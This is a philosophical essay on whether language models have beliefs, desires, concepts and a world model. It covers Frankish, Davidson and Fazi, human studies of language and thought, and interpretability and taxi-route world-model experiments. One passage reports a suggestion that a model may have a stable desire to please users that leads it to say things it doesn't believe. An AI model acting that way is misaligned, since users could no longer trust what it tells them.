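Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has the full set of attitudes, including beliefs and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Answering a question, they argue, requires beliefs about what was asked and an intention to reply, and these attitudes in turn require others. They conclude that if we are entitled to say that ChatGPT answers, we are entitled to credit it with the whole network of attitudes that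 answering involves.

They also reject two common reasons for doubt. The first is that a model is "just" autocomplete. They reply that a van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil and is still a work of art. The second is that models make bizarre mistakes. They reply that children make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and we don't conclude that children have no minds. Both replies are right, but they only remove objections. The positive argument depends on the claim that models really answer questions.

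The claim that ChatGPT answers questions is hard to assess because "answering" has more than one sense. A cash machine answers a request for a balance without having beliefs. If ChatGPT answers only in this sense, we can conclude nothing about its mind. A sceptic who thinks answering requires understanding and intention will deny that we have observed ChatGPT doing it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* to Cappelen and Dever, who say that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that consistent dialogue doesn't show that the impression is correct, because better performance might simply make the illusion stronger.

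The links between attitudes can also count against the conclusion. If answering requires a network of beliefs, desires and intentions, evidence that a model has no desires is evidence that it does not really answer. Cappelen and Dever need to say why we should be more confident that the model answers than that it lacks desires.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes many beliefs to language models but only one basic desire. He adopts Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them lets us predict its behaviour much better than we otherwise could. He applied this view to an early version of ChatGPT by asking it where the novelist Balzac was married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally who wanted to visit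 the town where Balzac married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted the general content of these replies only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

Frankish treats desires differently from beliefs, because he thinks we find out what a system wants by asking what it needs. People want to inform and warn one another because they are living, social creatures, whereas a model has no needs that informing anyone could satisfy. He concludes that a model wants only to play what he calls the chat game, which consists of producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. It resembles a chess computer, which we can treat as wanting to play chess but not as enjoying the game. So on his account, models do not assert, advise or warn, even though they have millions of beliefs.

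This is more careful than Cappelen and Dever's view, but it leaves open what the beliefs are about. Frankish considers the suggestion that ChatGPT has no belief about Balzac's wedding and believes only that a certain sentence is a good one to use in the game. He suspects that attributing either belief to ChatGPT would predict the same behaviour, and if so, his approach treats the two attributions as equivalent. But whether a model's thoughts reach beyond language depends on whether its beliefs are about the wedding or only about the sentence. To find out, we would have to look at the model's internal states, which Frankish's approach leaves out.

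Frankish's account of desire also needs testing on newer systems. Software agents built on language models now break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work. Frankish could say that it wants this only as a means of playing the game well, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions. They are more worried that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, since a believer should be more stable. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a model might have a stable desire to please users, which sometimes leads it to say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion is close to Frankish's, but supporting it would require a way to identify what a model believes apart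 from what it says.

Researchers have tried to find such beliefs with probes that sort true statements from false ones. Millière and Buckner report a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which these probes did worse than chance on negations of the kinds of statements they were trained on. The probes had probably detected a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, fit logically with other such states, work the same way across different topics, and guide what the model says. They argue that current methods do not yet meet this standard.

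### Kinds of knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim avoid some of these difficulties by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A model has what they call instrumental knowledge, which it gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument and shows in the tasks it can do. People have worldly knowledge, which relies on structured models of the world. The difference is partly a matter of degree, because a model may recover some worldly knowledge when its tasks make that worthwhile. For example, Othello-GPT's ability to produce legal moves is instrumental knowledge, and its representation of the board is a step towards worldly knowledge.

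One objection is that instrumental knowledge may not be knowledge. A calculator can do sums, but we don't usually say that it knows arithmetic. The distinction between the two kinds also applies to human knowledge. Frankish took his question about where Balzac was married from Dennett, who had learned the answer from a line in a Chekhov play and would bet on it "without much conviction". If Dennett knew the answer, he knew it mainly as a sentence and had very little of a structured model to support it.

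Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. For Davies, a person tacitly knows a rule if a single underlying state explains all the different things she does that fit the rule, even if she could not state the rule. This suggests a test for Frankish's example. If one internal state explains the replies about the wedding, the bride and Sally's trip, then changing that state should change all three. If each reply has a separate cause, it would be misleading to say that the model knows one fact about Balzac, even if that description predicts its answers well.

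## What putting content into words adds and leaves out

Language models learn mostly from what people have put into words. Anything people leave out is likely to be missing from a model too, unless the model can work it out from the rest. But words may also let people think things they could not otherwise think, and a model trained on text would then benefit too.

The Whorf hypothesis, named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, is the idea that a person's language shapes what she can think. It covers two different claims. A word might create a concept, so that nobody could have the concept without the word or something like it. Or a word might only help people use a concept they already have, for instance by making something easier to remember. We can sometimes find out which is happening by testing people who lack certain words.

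### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, seem to have no number words. For *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) put spools of thread on a table one at a time and asked six Pirahã speakers how many there were. All six used the word *hói* for a single spool. But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used *hói* for as many as six spools, so it probably means something more like "few" than "one".

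The researchers then asked fourteen adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools, in five tasks. Nine of the adults did the last task.

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even line | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line running away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line that they then hid behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
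| Dropped one by one into a cup the participant couldn't see into | 12 of 36 |

In the last three tasks, people's errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. The standard deviation of their answers was 15% to 21% of the true number, so with eight spools they would typically have been off by one or two.

The first two tasks are evidence against the claim that number words create the concept of exact quantity, the idea that adding or removing one thing changes how many there are. Someone without this idea would have no reason to prefer eight balloons to seven when there were eight spools. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities when we can't line things up and compare them. A companion paper, *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008), reports that English speakers match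 quantities as the Pirahã do if something stops them from counting.

But a person can get the first two tasks right by putting one balloon next to each spool, without thinking about the total. Frank and colleagues point this out, and say they have no evidence that the Pirahã represent the exact size of large sets. So the answer depends on which concept we mean. The Pirahã in this study had the idea that one more makes a difference, but they may not have had the concept of *eight*, which someone can apply to spools on a table and then to balloons an hour later. The English speakers who were prevented from counting had that concept, even though they scored no better.

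The evidence for the first two tasks is also disputed. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that Pirahã speakers made mistakes even when the objects were in an evenly spaced line. Frank and colleagues suspect that this was because he used batteries, which rolled on an uneven surface. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found the same mistakes in another village in 2012, and suggested that the people Frank's team tested had already had some training with invented number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* therefore gives language a fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three. If that is right, number words do come close to creating a concept.

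### Learning that people can be wrong

The best evidence that language creates a concept comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf children who had no sign language met at a centre for special education in Managua and began to create one. Children who arrived later learned it from them and developed it further.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adolescent and adult users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years and gave them a false-belief task that required very little language. The adults who had learned the earliest form of the language used few signs for mental states such as thinking, and they did not show that they understood false beliefs, despite many years of experience with other people. Some of them learned more of the language during the study, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

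The improvement is stronger evidence than the difference between the older and younger signers, because the two groups also differed in other ways. But people who learn more signs also have more and better conversations, in which others say what they are thinking and explain misunderstandings. The study cannot show whether the signers needed the words for mental states or the conversations in order to improve.

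Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguans aged between 26 and 35 who had never learned an established language. They were homesigners, people who rely on gestures they have largely invented themselves. In one task, the experimenter held up two pictures back to back, so that the participant might see a cat while the experimenter saw a cap. All four could identify what the experimenter saw. They also did as well as other groups at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed, but they did not pass false-belief tasks.

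Six people who had helped to create Nicaraguan Sign Language did better, though not all passed. So did a group of hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling, so lack of schooling alone probably doesn't explain why the homesigners failed. Four homesigners is a very small group, but the pattern fits other work. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested 35 deaf young people in Peru with differing experience of language, and 34 of them passed the task with the photograph. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children whose language is delayed do better on false-belief tasks if they know more words and can understand clauses like the one in "She thinks that the cat is in the oak". This is true even of tasks that use hardly any words,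 so the children are not just misunderstanding the instructions.

PH still reasoned well about false beliefs after losing most of his grammar, so an adult may no longer need language for such reasoning. These cases suggest that people normally need language to acquire the concept of a false belief but can keep it without much language.

That would support one of Davidson's premises and undermine another. He held that a creature can get the concept of belief only by communicating in language, and the homesigners, who have little language, seem to lack the concept. But they plainly have beliefs, since they get on well with their families and neighbours and can tell an experimenter what is on her side of a picture. So a person can apparently have beliefs without the concept of belief, which Davidson denied. He could again count such gestures as a simple language, since homesign has some grammar,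 and say that it supplies at least the idea of being incorrect. The photograph task doesn't show that homesigners have this idea, though, because an old photograph is out of date rather than mistaken.

### Two words for blue

Russian has no single word for blue, only *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Earlier experiments found that people are more likely to confuse two colours in memory if their language has one name for both. Critics such as Steven Pinker replied that this is no surprise, since people who remember both a colour and its name have two chances of getting it right.

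In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) therefore kept all the colours in view. They showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower squares matched the upper one. When the two lower squares were similar shades, Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds on average to answer if both shades had the same Russian name, and 1,164 if they had different names. English speakers showed no such difference.

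The 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to silently rehearse a string of digits during the task, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. So the colour names seem to have helped because the speakers were using them at that moment, perhaps without noticing, and not because a lifetime of speaking Russian had changed how the colours looked.

When the Russian speakers had no second task, they were faster with pairs of similar shades that had different names, but also less accurate, at 87% against 93%. They may have been rushing. However, when they also did the spatial task, they were still 109 milliseconds faster and no less accurate, so rushing can't explain the whole effect.

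Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, think that colour terms affect perception even when people aren't attending to colour. Greek, like Russian, has separate words for light and dark blue. The researchers measured the brain's automatic response to a change of shade while people were looking out for a shape. Greek speakers responded more strongly to a change between light and dark blue than to a similar change in green, and English speakers did not. A simulation in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* suggests how this could happen. Networks that learned colour terms like those of Russian came to represent the blues as more different from each other than networks that learned English terms did (11.93 versus 7.92 on the measure used). The two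 kinds of network hardly differed on greens.

These results don't show that a language gives its speakers a new colour concept. In Winawer and colleagues' study, the English speakers who sorted the twenty blues into light and dark drew the line in almost the same place as the Russian speakers did, so English speakers already had the distinction. Russian speakers just have to use it all the time, and the benefit was about an eighth of a second on the harder pairs.

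### More shades than words

Both groups in that experiment chose the right square about 96% of the time, even though an English speaker would have called all the squares blue. People can evidently see differences they have no names for. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that we have a separate concept for each of the huge number of shades we can tell apart. If we don't, then what we see has some nonconceptual content, meaning content we can have without the concepts needed to state it. This would be a problem for McDowell, who thinks that all the content of our experience is conceptual.

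McDowell replies in *Mind and World* that we have the concepts we need because we can say "that shade". Someone looking at a paint chip may not know a name for its colour, but she can still think that her kitchen would look good in that shade. Her concept is exactly as fine-grained as her experience because the chip determines which shade she means. McDowell adds that she must be able to remember the shade for at least a short time after she looks away, since otherwise she would not have a concept she could use in further thoughts.

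This last requirement is a problem for McDowell because, as Diana Raffman and Sean Kelly have pointed out, we see finer differences than we can remember. Suppose the woman can tell two chips apart when they are side by side. The assistant takes both away and brings one back a few seconds later, and she can't tell which one it is. By McDowell's own standard, she had no concept of that exact shade, although she saw it. He could say that the ability only has to last an instant, or drop the requirement. But an ability that is gone before she can use it in a second thought is hardly a concept in the ordinary sense.

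Other critics of the reply object that "that shade" picks out a colour for her only because she already sees the colour, so her seeing it can't depend on the concept. McDowell can answer that neither has to come first, and that her ability to think about the shade is involved in her seeing it. This objection is less serious for him than the one about memory, because he never claimed that people form the concept before they look.

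Even if McDowell is right about experience, his reply does not help a reader. The words "that shade" convey almost nothing to a reader who can't see the chip. If the writer adds that it is a greyish green, a little darker than sage, a reader who has seen sage can imagine the colour fairly accurately. A system trained on text alone has seen neither the chip nor sage, so it has only the comparisons.

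### Skill and its description

Hubert Dreyfus argued that words miss something more basic than a shade of colour. In a 2005 lecture and a long exchange with McDowell, he claimed that people absorbed in a skilled activity respond to their situation directly, without concepts. A driver changes gear, and a chess master playing at great speed sees where to move, without following reasons they could state. On Dreyfus's view, when they step back and describe what they were doing, they replace that direct response with something else rather than report content that was there all along.

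Dreyfus's favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, second baseman for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch was one of the best fielders in baseball until he began to think about how he threw the ball. After that, he often could not make an easy throw to first base, though he could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think. Dreyfus says that Knoblauch took up a "free, distanced orientation" towards the ball, a phrase of Gadamer's that McDowell had adopted.

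McDowell accepts the description of Knoblauch but not the conclusion. The example shows that thinking can spoil a skill when it becomes detached from what the person is doing, but not that the person's mind is absent when all goes well. He compares a person catching a frisbee with a dog doing the same. Neither deliberates, but if someone asks the person why she caught it, she can answer, even if she only says that she felt like it. So she had a concept of what she was doing, namely catching *this*.

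McDowell seems right that an action can be intelligent without deliberation, and Dreyfus's examples don't rule this out. But "I'm catching this" says what a person is doing and leaves out nearly everything about how she does it, such as when to close her hand. Like "that shade", the word "this" gets its content from something that only the people present can see or feel. So Dreyfus is closer to the truth about how much of a skill can be written down, whichever of them is right about concepts.

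Some experimental evidence suggests that describing a skill can interfere with it. In a 2008 study, Flegal and Anderson asked golfers to spend five minutes either describing in detail how they had just putted or doing an unrelated verbal task. The better golfers who described their putting needed more attempts to return to their earlier standard than those who did the other task. The less skilled golfers were not harmed in this way by describing their putting, and may still have been relying on instructions they could put into words.

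### Describing a face

Describing what we have seen can also make it harder to recognise. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short film of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up of photographs. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. One explanation was that a rough description had interfered with a much more detailed visual memory.

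Later experiments often found a smaller effect or none, so dozens of laboratories together repeated the study in two versions (Alogna and colleagues, 2014). When people described the robber straight after the film and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the description made them 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. When they described him after the 20 minutes, just before the line-up, it made them 16 points less likely.

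So the effect is real but smaller than the first experiment suggested, and it depends heavily on timing. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words permanently replace the picture, because an early description should then do as much harm as a late one. Describing a face feature by feature may instead put people in the wrong frame of mind for recognising it, since we usually recognise faces as a whole. Another possibility is that people who had struggled to describe the robber remembered him just as well but became more cautious, and so might have said he wasn't in the line-up, when in fact he always was. A line-up without him would help to settle this, because cautious people would do better at it.

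### Colour without sight

People blind from birth can learn about colour only from what others say and what they work out for themselves. They are therefore the closest human case to a system that learns about colour from text, although they also touch and hear coloured things and move among them.

In a 2019 study, Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by size, shape, texture and colour. The two groups disagreed most about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance from stated facts, since it is much easier to say that flamingos are pink than to describe their shape. The blind participants seemed instead to work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it probably has feathers and a beak, but can infer very little about its colour.

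A second study by the same group, in 2021, had more favourable results. Blind adults agreed less than sighted adults about the usual colours of particular things, but both made much the same judgements about whether two things of the same kind would share a colour. Both thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, but that two cars might well not be. They extended these judgements to objects the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

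Blind people who have never seen a colour can understand a good deal about what colours are for and how they are distributed among things, even where they don't know individual facts. This fits Chalmers's view that a thinker with only language could have the concept of red without fully mastering it. It also suggests that what someone can learn from words depends more on whether a fact follows from other things she knows than on how easy it is to state.

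### What a model's concepts lack

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of our concepts language models get from text. They had several models rate 4,442 English words and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through sight, touch or smell, or act on it with the hands, feet or another part of the body.

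Models matched people best on ratings that had little to do with the senses, less well on ratings about the senses, and worst on ratings about parts of the body. Writers tend to leave out what readers already know. For example, people often write about how lovely flowers are, but they seldom mention bending down and holding the stem to smell one.

Models that had also learned from images gave vision-related ratings closer to people's. These models differed from the text-only ones in other ways, including size, so the comparison does not prove that the images caused the difference. But there is no obvious reason why greater size alone would help with vision more than with anything else, so the images are a plausible cause. If they are the cause, then adding a sense mainly improves a model's grasp of what that sense covers, and training on images will not do much for its grasp of what it is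 like to lift something.

A model can rate "flower" correctly for smell using the information that people smell flowers, which it could get from text. Its scores could therefore improve a great deal without bringing it any closer to the smell itself. A poor score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks a concept altogether, since a blind person would also rate some words differently from a sighted one. The models Xu and colleagues tested are also a few generations old. The order of the results is more likely to last than the size of the gaps, because the order reflects what people bother to write down.

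### Whether a model's concepts depend on words

A concept in a model might be tied to particular words, or it might be more like a thought that several words could express. The states that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across three languages suggested the second. Wendler and colleagues reached a more qualified result in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They gave Llama 2 tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese and worked out which word the network would have produced if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the English word was often more probable than the Chinese one, which became the more probable only near the end. They concluded that the network's concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, but are not simply English words.

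Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have since tested the connection with words much more directly, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that dispose the model to say a certain word, either next or later on. They calculated how a small change to the activations at each layer would alter the network's final activations, then averaged the results over a thousand passages of text, which leaves out effects specific to a single passage. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer. If *h* is the layer's activations and *W* is the matrix that turns the network's final activations into word scores, then *WJh*, with some rescaling, gives a score for every word the model might be disposed to say.

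The words with high scores often appear in neither the input nor the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that corresponds to "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed to 6. When they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" scored highly in the middle layers, and swapping it for the English "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". So the words these states are linked to need not be in the language the model is using.

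Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of a concept's representation consists of states like these. They asked the model to tell them about a concept, such as lightning, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. The verbalizable part, made up of directions linked to single words, accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variance in what remained. Yet it had most of the influence on what the model said. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the verbalizable part for that of a different sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

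Variance in activations does not measure content, so it would be a mistake to compare the other 93% with what people see but can't put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that many of the features lying mostly outside the verbalizable part record grammar and other low-level details of the text. Their method also covers only single-token words, so it may miss concepts that take two or three tokens to express. Some of the 93% could represent something about lightning that has no ready name, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

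A different experiment gives better evidence that the model uses information it doesn't hold in verbalizable form. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish that never named the language, and swapped the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. In other passages, the model ended its lines at about the right length, although a number appeared among the verbalizable states only when the researchers asked how long the line was.

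This looks rather like the difference between a skill and a description of it. The model can write Spanish or break a line in the right place without using the states it needs to report what it is doing or to use the information for something new. Its ability to do the task without those states seems to fit Dreyfus's account of skill, though the model's skill is still a skill with words. Its need for them in reporting and in new uses resembles Bermúdez's claim that we need words to examine our own thoughts. But the states are not sentences and have no evident grammar, so they don't support his argument that examining thoughts requires the structure of a sentence.

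When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's strongest verbalizable states, it got much worse at solving school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once. It did much better if it could write out its steps. They suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal states. Number words have a similar use. In the Pirahã study, people who had none could match a quantity in front of them but lost track of it once it was out of sight.

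Nearly all these results come from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The method is also less reliable for some concepts than for others. Swapping one country for another usually changed the model's answers in the expected way, but swapping small numbers often did not. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other form, or its states for them do not correspond to the words "three" and "four".

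## Whether a language model has a world of its own or shares ours

In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model builds a world of its own, "not the world as such but a world". She accepts that a model has no access to anything outside itself and that its words don't refer to our world. But training leaves it with a huge number of representations, all related to one another, and she thinks these form a stable, if imperfect, whole, which is the model's world.

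The idea comes from Immanuel Kant. A person who walks around a maple gets a series of different views, and Kant thought her mind has to combine them before they can be views of one tree. He called this synthesis and thought it required a single thinker to whom all the views belong. Fazi thinks a language model also combines its representations, but that the result has the unity of a structure, not of a self. For example, a model can link the English word "sea" to the Italian "mare", but it can't link either word to childhood summers by the Mediterranean. She leaves open whether models understand what they produce.

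The media theorist Shane Denson agrees with her that models produce real language but denies that they have a separate world. His reply, *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), takes its title and its main argument from Davidson.

### Davidson against separate worlds

Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) attacks the idea that people with very different languages or theories live in different worlds. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for instance, had written that scientists "work in different worlds" before and after a scientific revolution. As Denson presents it, Davidson's argument goes roughly like this:

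1. Anyone with a conceptual scheme, a way of sorting and describing things, has a language that expresses it. So two people have different schemes only if we can't translate one person's language into the other's.
2. Suppose we can't translate any of it. Then we have no reason to think it is a language, because we recognise a language by making sense of some of what its speakers say.
3. Suppose we can translate most of it but not all. To get that far, we had to assume that the speakers agree with us about a great deal, since we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time.
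4. So we can identify differences only against a background of agreement about the same things. Nothing could show us that someone had a wholly different scheme, or lived in a separate world that went with it.

The friend who calls a duck a cormorant illustrates the third step. To work out what has gone wrong, we have to assume that she sees a bird and has mostly ordinary beliefs about birds.

Denson applies the argument to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that a model makes up. Suppose a chatbot cites a book that nobody wrote. We can call the citation false only if we take its words to be about books and authors in our world. Denson thinks the words are connected to our world through the people who wrote the training text. He describes these people as the model's external senses because they have the senses it lacks.

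Hallucinations support the claim that a model's words are about our world, but they don't show that the model shares it. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. Denson leaves this out, because we don't normally suppose that a chatbot believes anything. But that means we are interpreting a text rather than a speaker, and a text can be about our world even if whatever produced it has no world. Davidson thought much the same about a computer whose programmer had given it only rules for connecting "dog" with other words.

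### Errors for us and errors for the model

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), Fazi compares hallucinations to glitches, which bother the person at the screen but not the machine. A model produces a likely continuation in the same way whether the result is true or false, so plausibility and falsehood exist only for its readers. "There is no shared ontology to assume here, only shared tokens," she writes. For the model, she argues, an output is true as long as it coheres with the rest of what it has encoded.

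Fazi is right that nothing special happens inside a model when it makes up a book. But a system can go wrong without doing anything unusual, as the dog's eyes do when they misjudge a distance. Coherence, her standard of truth, is also a strange one, because a carefully edited fantasy novel is coherent and nobody thinks this makes its events true for the novel. If coherence is the standard, a model that gives two dates for one wedding is wrong by its own standard, even if no reader notices. And if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training can give an internal state the function of tracking Paris, a model can also be wrong about Paris even if nobody checks.

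Fazi also rejects the link between understanding and translation in Davidson's first two steps. Philosophers of science have objected that we can learn a vocabulary by using it, as children do, without being able to translate it. A historian can learn to talk about phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, although no modern word means the same. This is a good objection to Davidson, but it gives Fazi little support, because the historian learns the word by seeing what the chemists said about things we also have, such as candles and metals. Understanding without translation seems to need a shared world even more than translation does.

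Fazi is most interested in the failure of translation between a model's vectors and human concepts. Denson points out that we can't translate the electrical activity in a speaker's brain into her words either. That is no reason to think that her brain has a separate world, because brain activity isn't a language that we have tried and failed to understand.

Fazi concludes that there are three worlds: the machines', ours, and one that we share with them. She compares models to aliens who land on Earth, since they would still approach us from their own world. But such aliens would have crossed the same space that our telescopes look into, and an accurate star map of theirs would show some of the same stars as ours. They would share our world but have a different point of view and history, which is what Denson thinks about models. Fazi denies being a relativist, so she presumably does not mean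 that each model has its own set of facts. If "a world" means only an internal organisation of representations, Denson could accept that models have their own. The interesting part of Fazi's claim is then that this organisation is a coherent whole and that it is the model's own rather than a version of ours, and experiments bear on both points.

### A map made of taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. The transformers learned to predict the next direction and never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One transformer was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes with simulated traffic,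 and a third on routes that turned at random.

All three did well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. But predicting a legal turn can be too easy a test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand discs. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board.

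They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. They checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations in each case. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Treating two routes to the same corner alike (perfect score 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
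|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was not just making occasional random errors while using a correct map.

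If they are right, it is hard to find a coherent whole in these networks. In them, whether a corner had a street to the north could depend on how the taxi had reached it. Fazi allows that a model's whole is imperfect, but with a score of 0.05 there is little that could be called a whole. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in ordinary language models with a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on treating two different sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a model can solve a problem perfectly without a consistent picture of the situation.

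### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering network and found an accurate map after all. Each intersection had its own pattern of activation. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They could also usually predict which intersection a given turn would lead to.

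To test whether the network used these patterns, they removed the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the one for another corner, from which a different turn would reach the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right turn for the new corner in more than half of the trials. The network also had a state that encoded the direction of the destination. When they disabled this state, the turns were still legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

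The network's errors came mainly from misidentifying the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so a strong signal for the wrong intersection can override a weak signal for the correct one. This happened most often on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

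Beckmann and colleagues correct Vafa's conclusion only for the network trained on wandering routes. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read just 13% and 17% of the intersections, so those networks do seem to lack a good map. Wandering routes approach each corner from many sides, and this variety probably helps. The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state produces a map closer to the real one from the same kind of data.

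The corrected result gives Fazi more support on coherence but less on separateness. The network with the most coherent organisation is also the one whose organisation best matches Manhattan, because the training routes came from real streets, which kept them consistent. Although we need a map to discover the network's errors, they do not seem to exist only for us. When the pattern for the wrong corner takes over, it conflicts with the route the taxi has taken, and this conflict explains the illegal turn that follows.

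The way the network organises its map also bears on Gadamer's contrast between an environment and a world. Corners that allow the same turns have similar patterns, so when the network mistakes one corner for another, the turn it picks is usually still legal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had also found signs that networks group situations by the moves they permit. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell one corner from another. Animals, in Gadamer's account, deal with their surroundings by grouping places according to what they can do there. Telling apart two places that offer the same options is at least a step beyond that, and the network learned to do it without using anything like a statement.

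As with Othello, however, only the source of the data ties these states to Manhattan, and a city with the same layout would have produced the same network. Taxi routes are also much tidier than ordinary text, which contains novels, lies and disagreements. A language model could have a good map of some subjects and something like the spaghetti map of others.

### Whether separate models end up alike

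In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different material increasingly build the same world. If each model built a world of its own, we might expect those worlds to differ. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures whose vectors were closest to its own, did the same for its caption, and counted how many of these neighbours matched. If six out of ten matched, the picture scored 0.6. With *n* pairs, the average score by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand pairs.

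The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that pictures and text are both projections of a single reality and that models are converging on a statistical model of that reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's comparison of ordinary experience to watching shadows on a cave wall.

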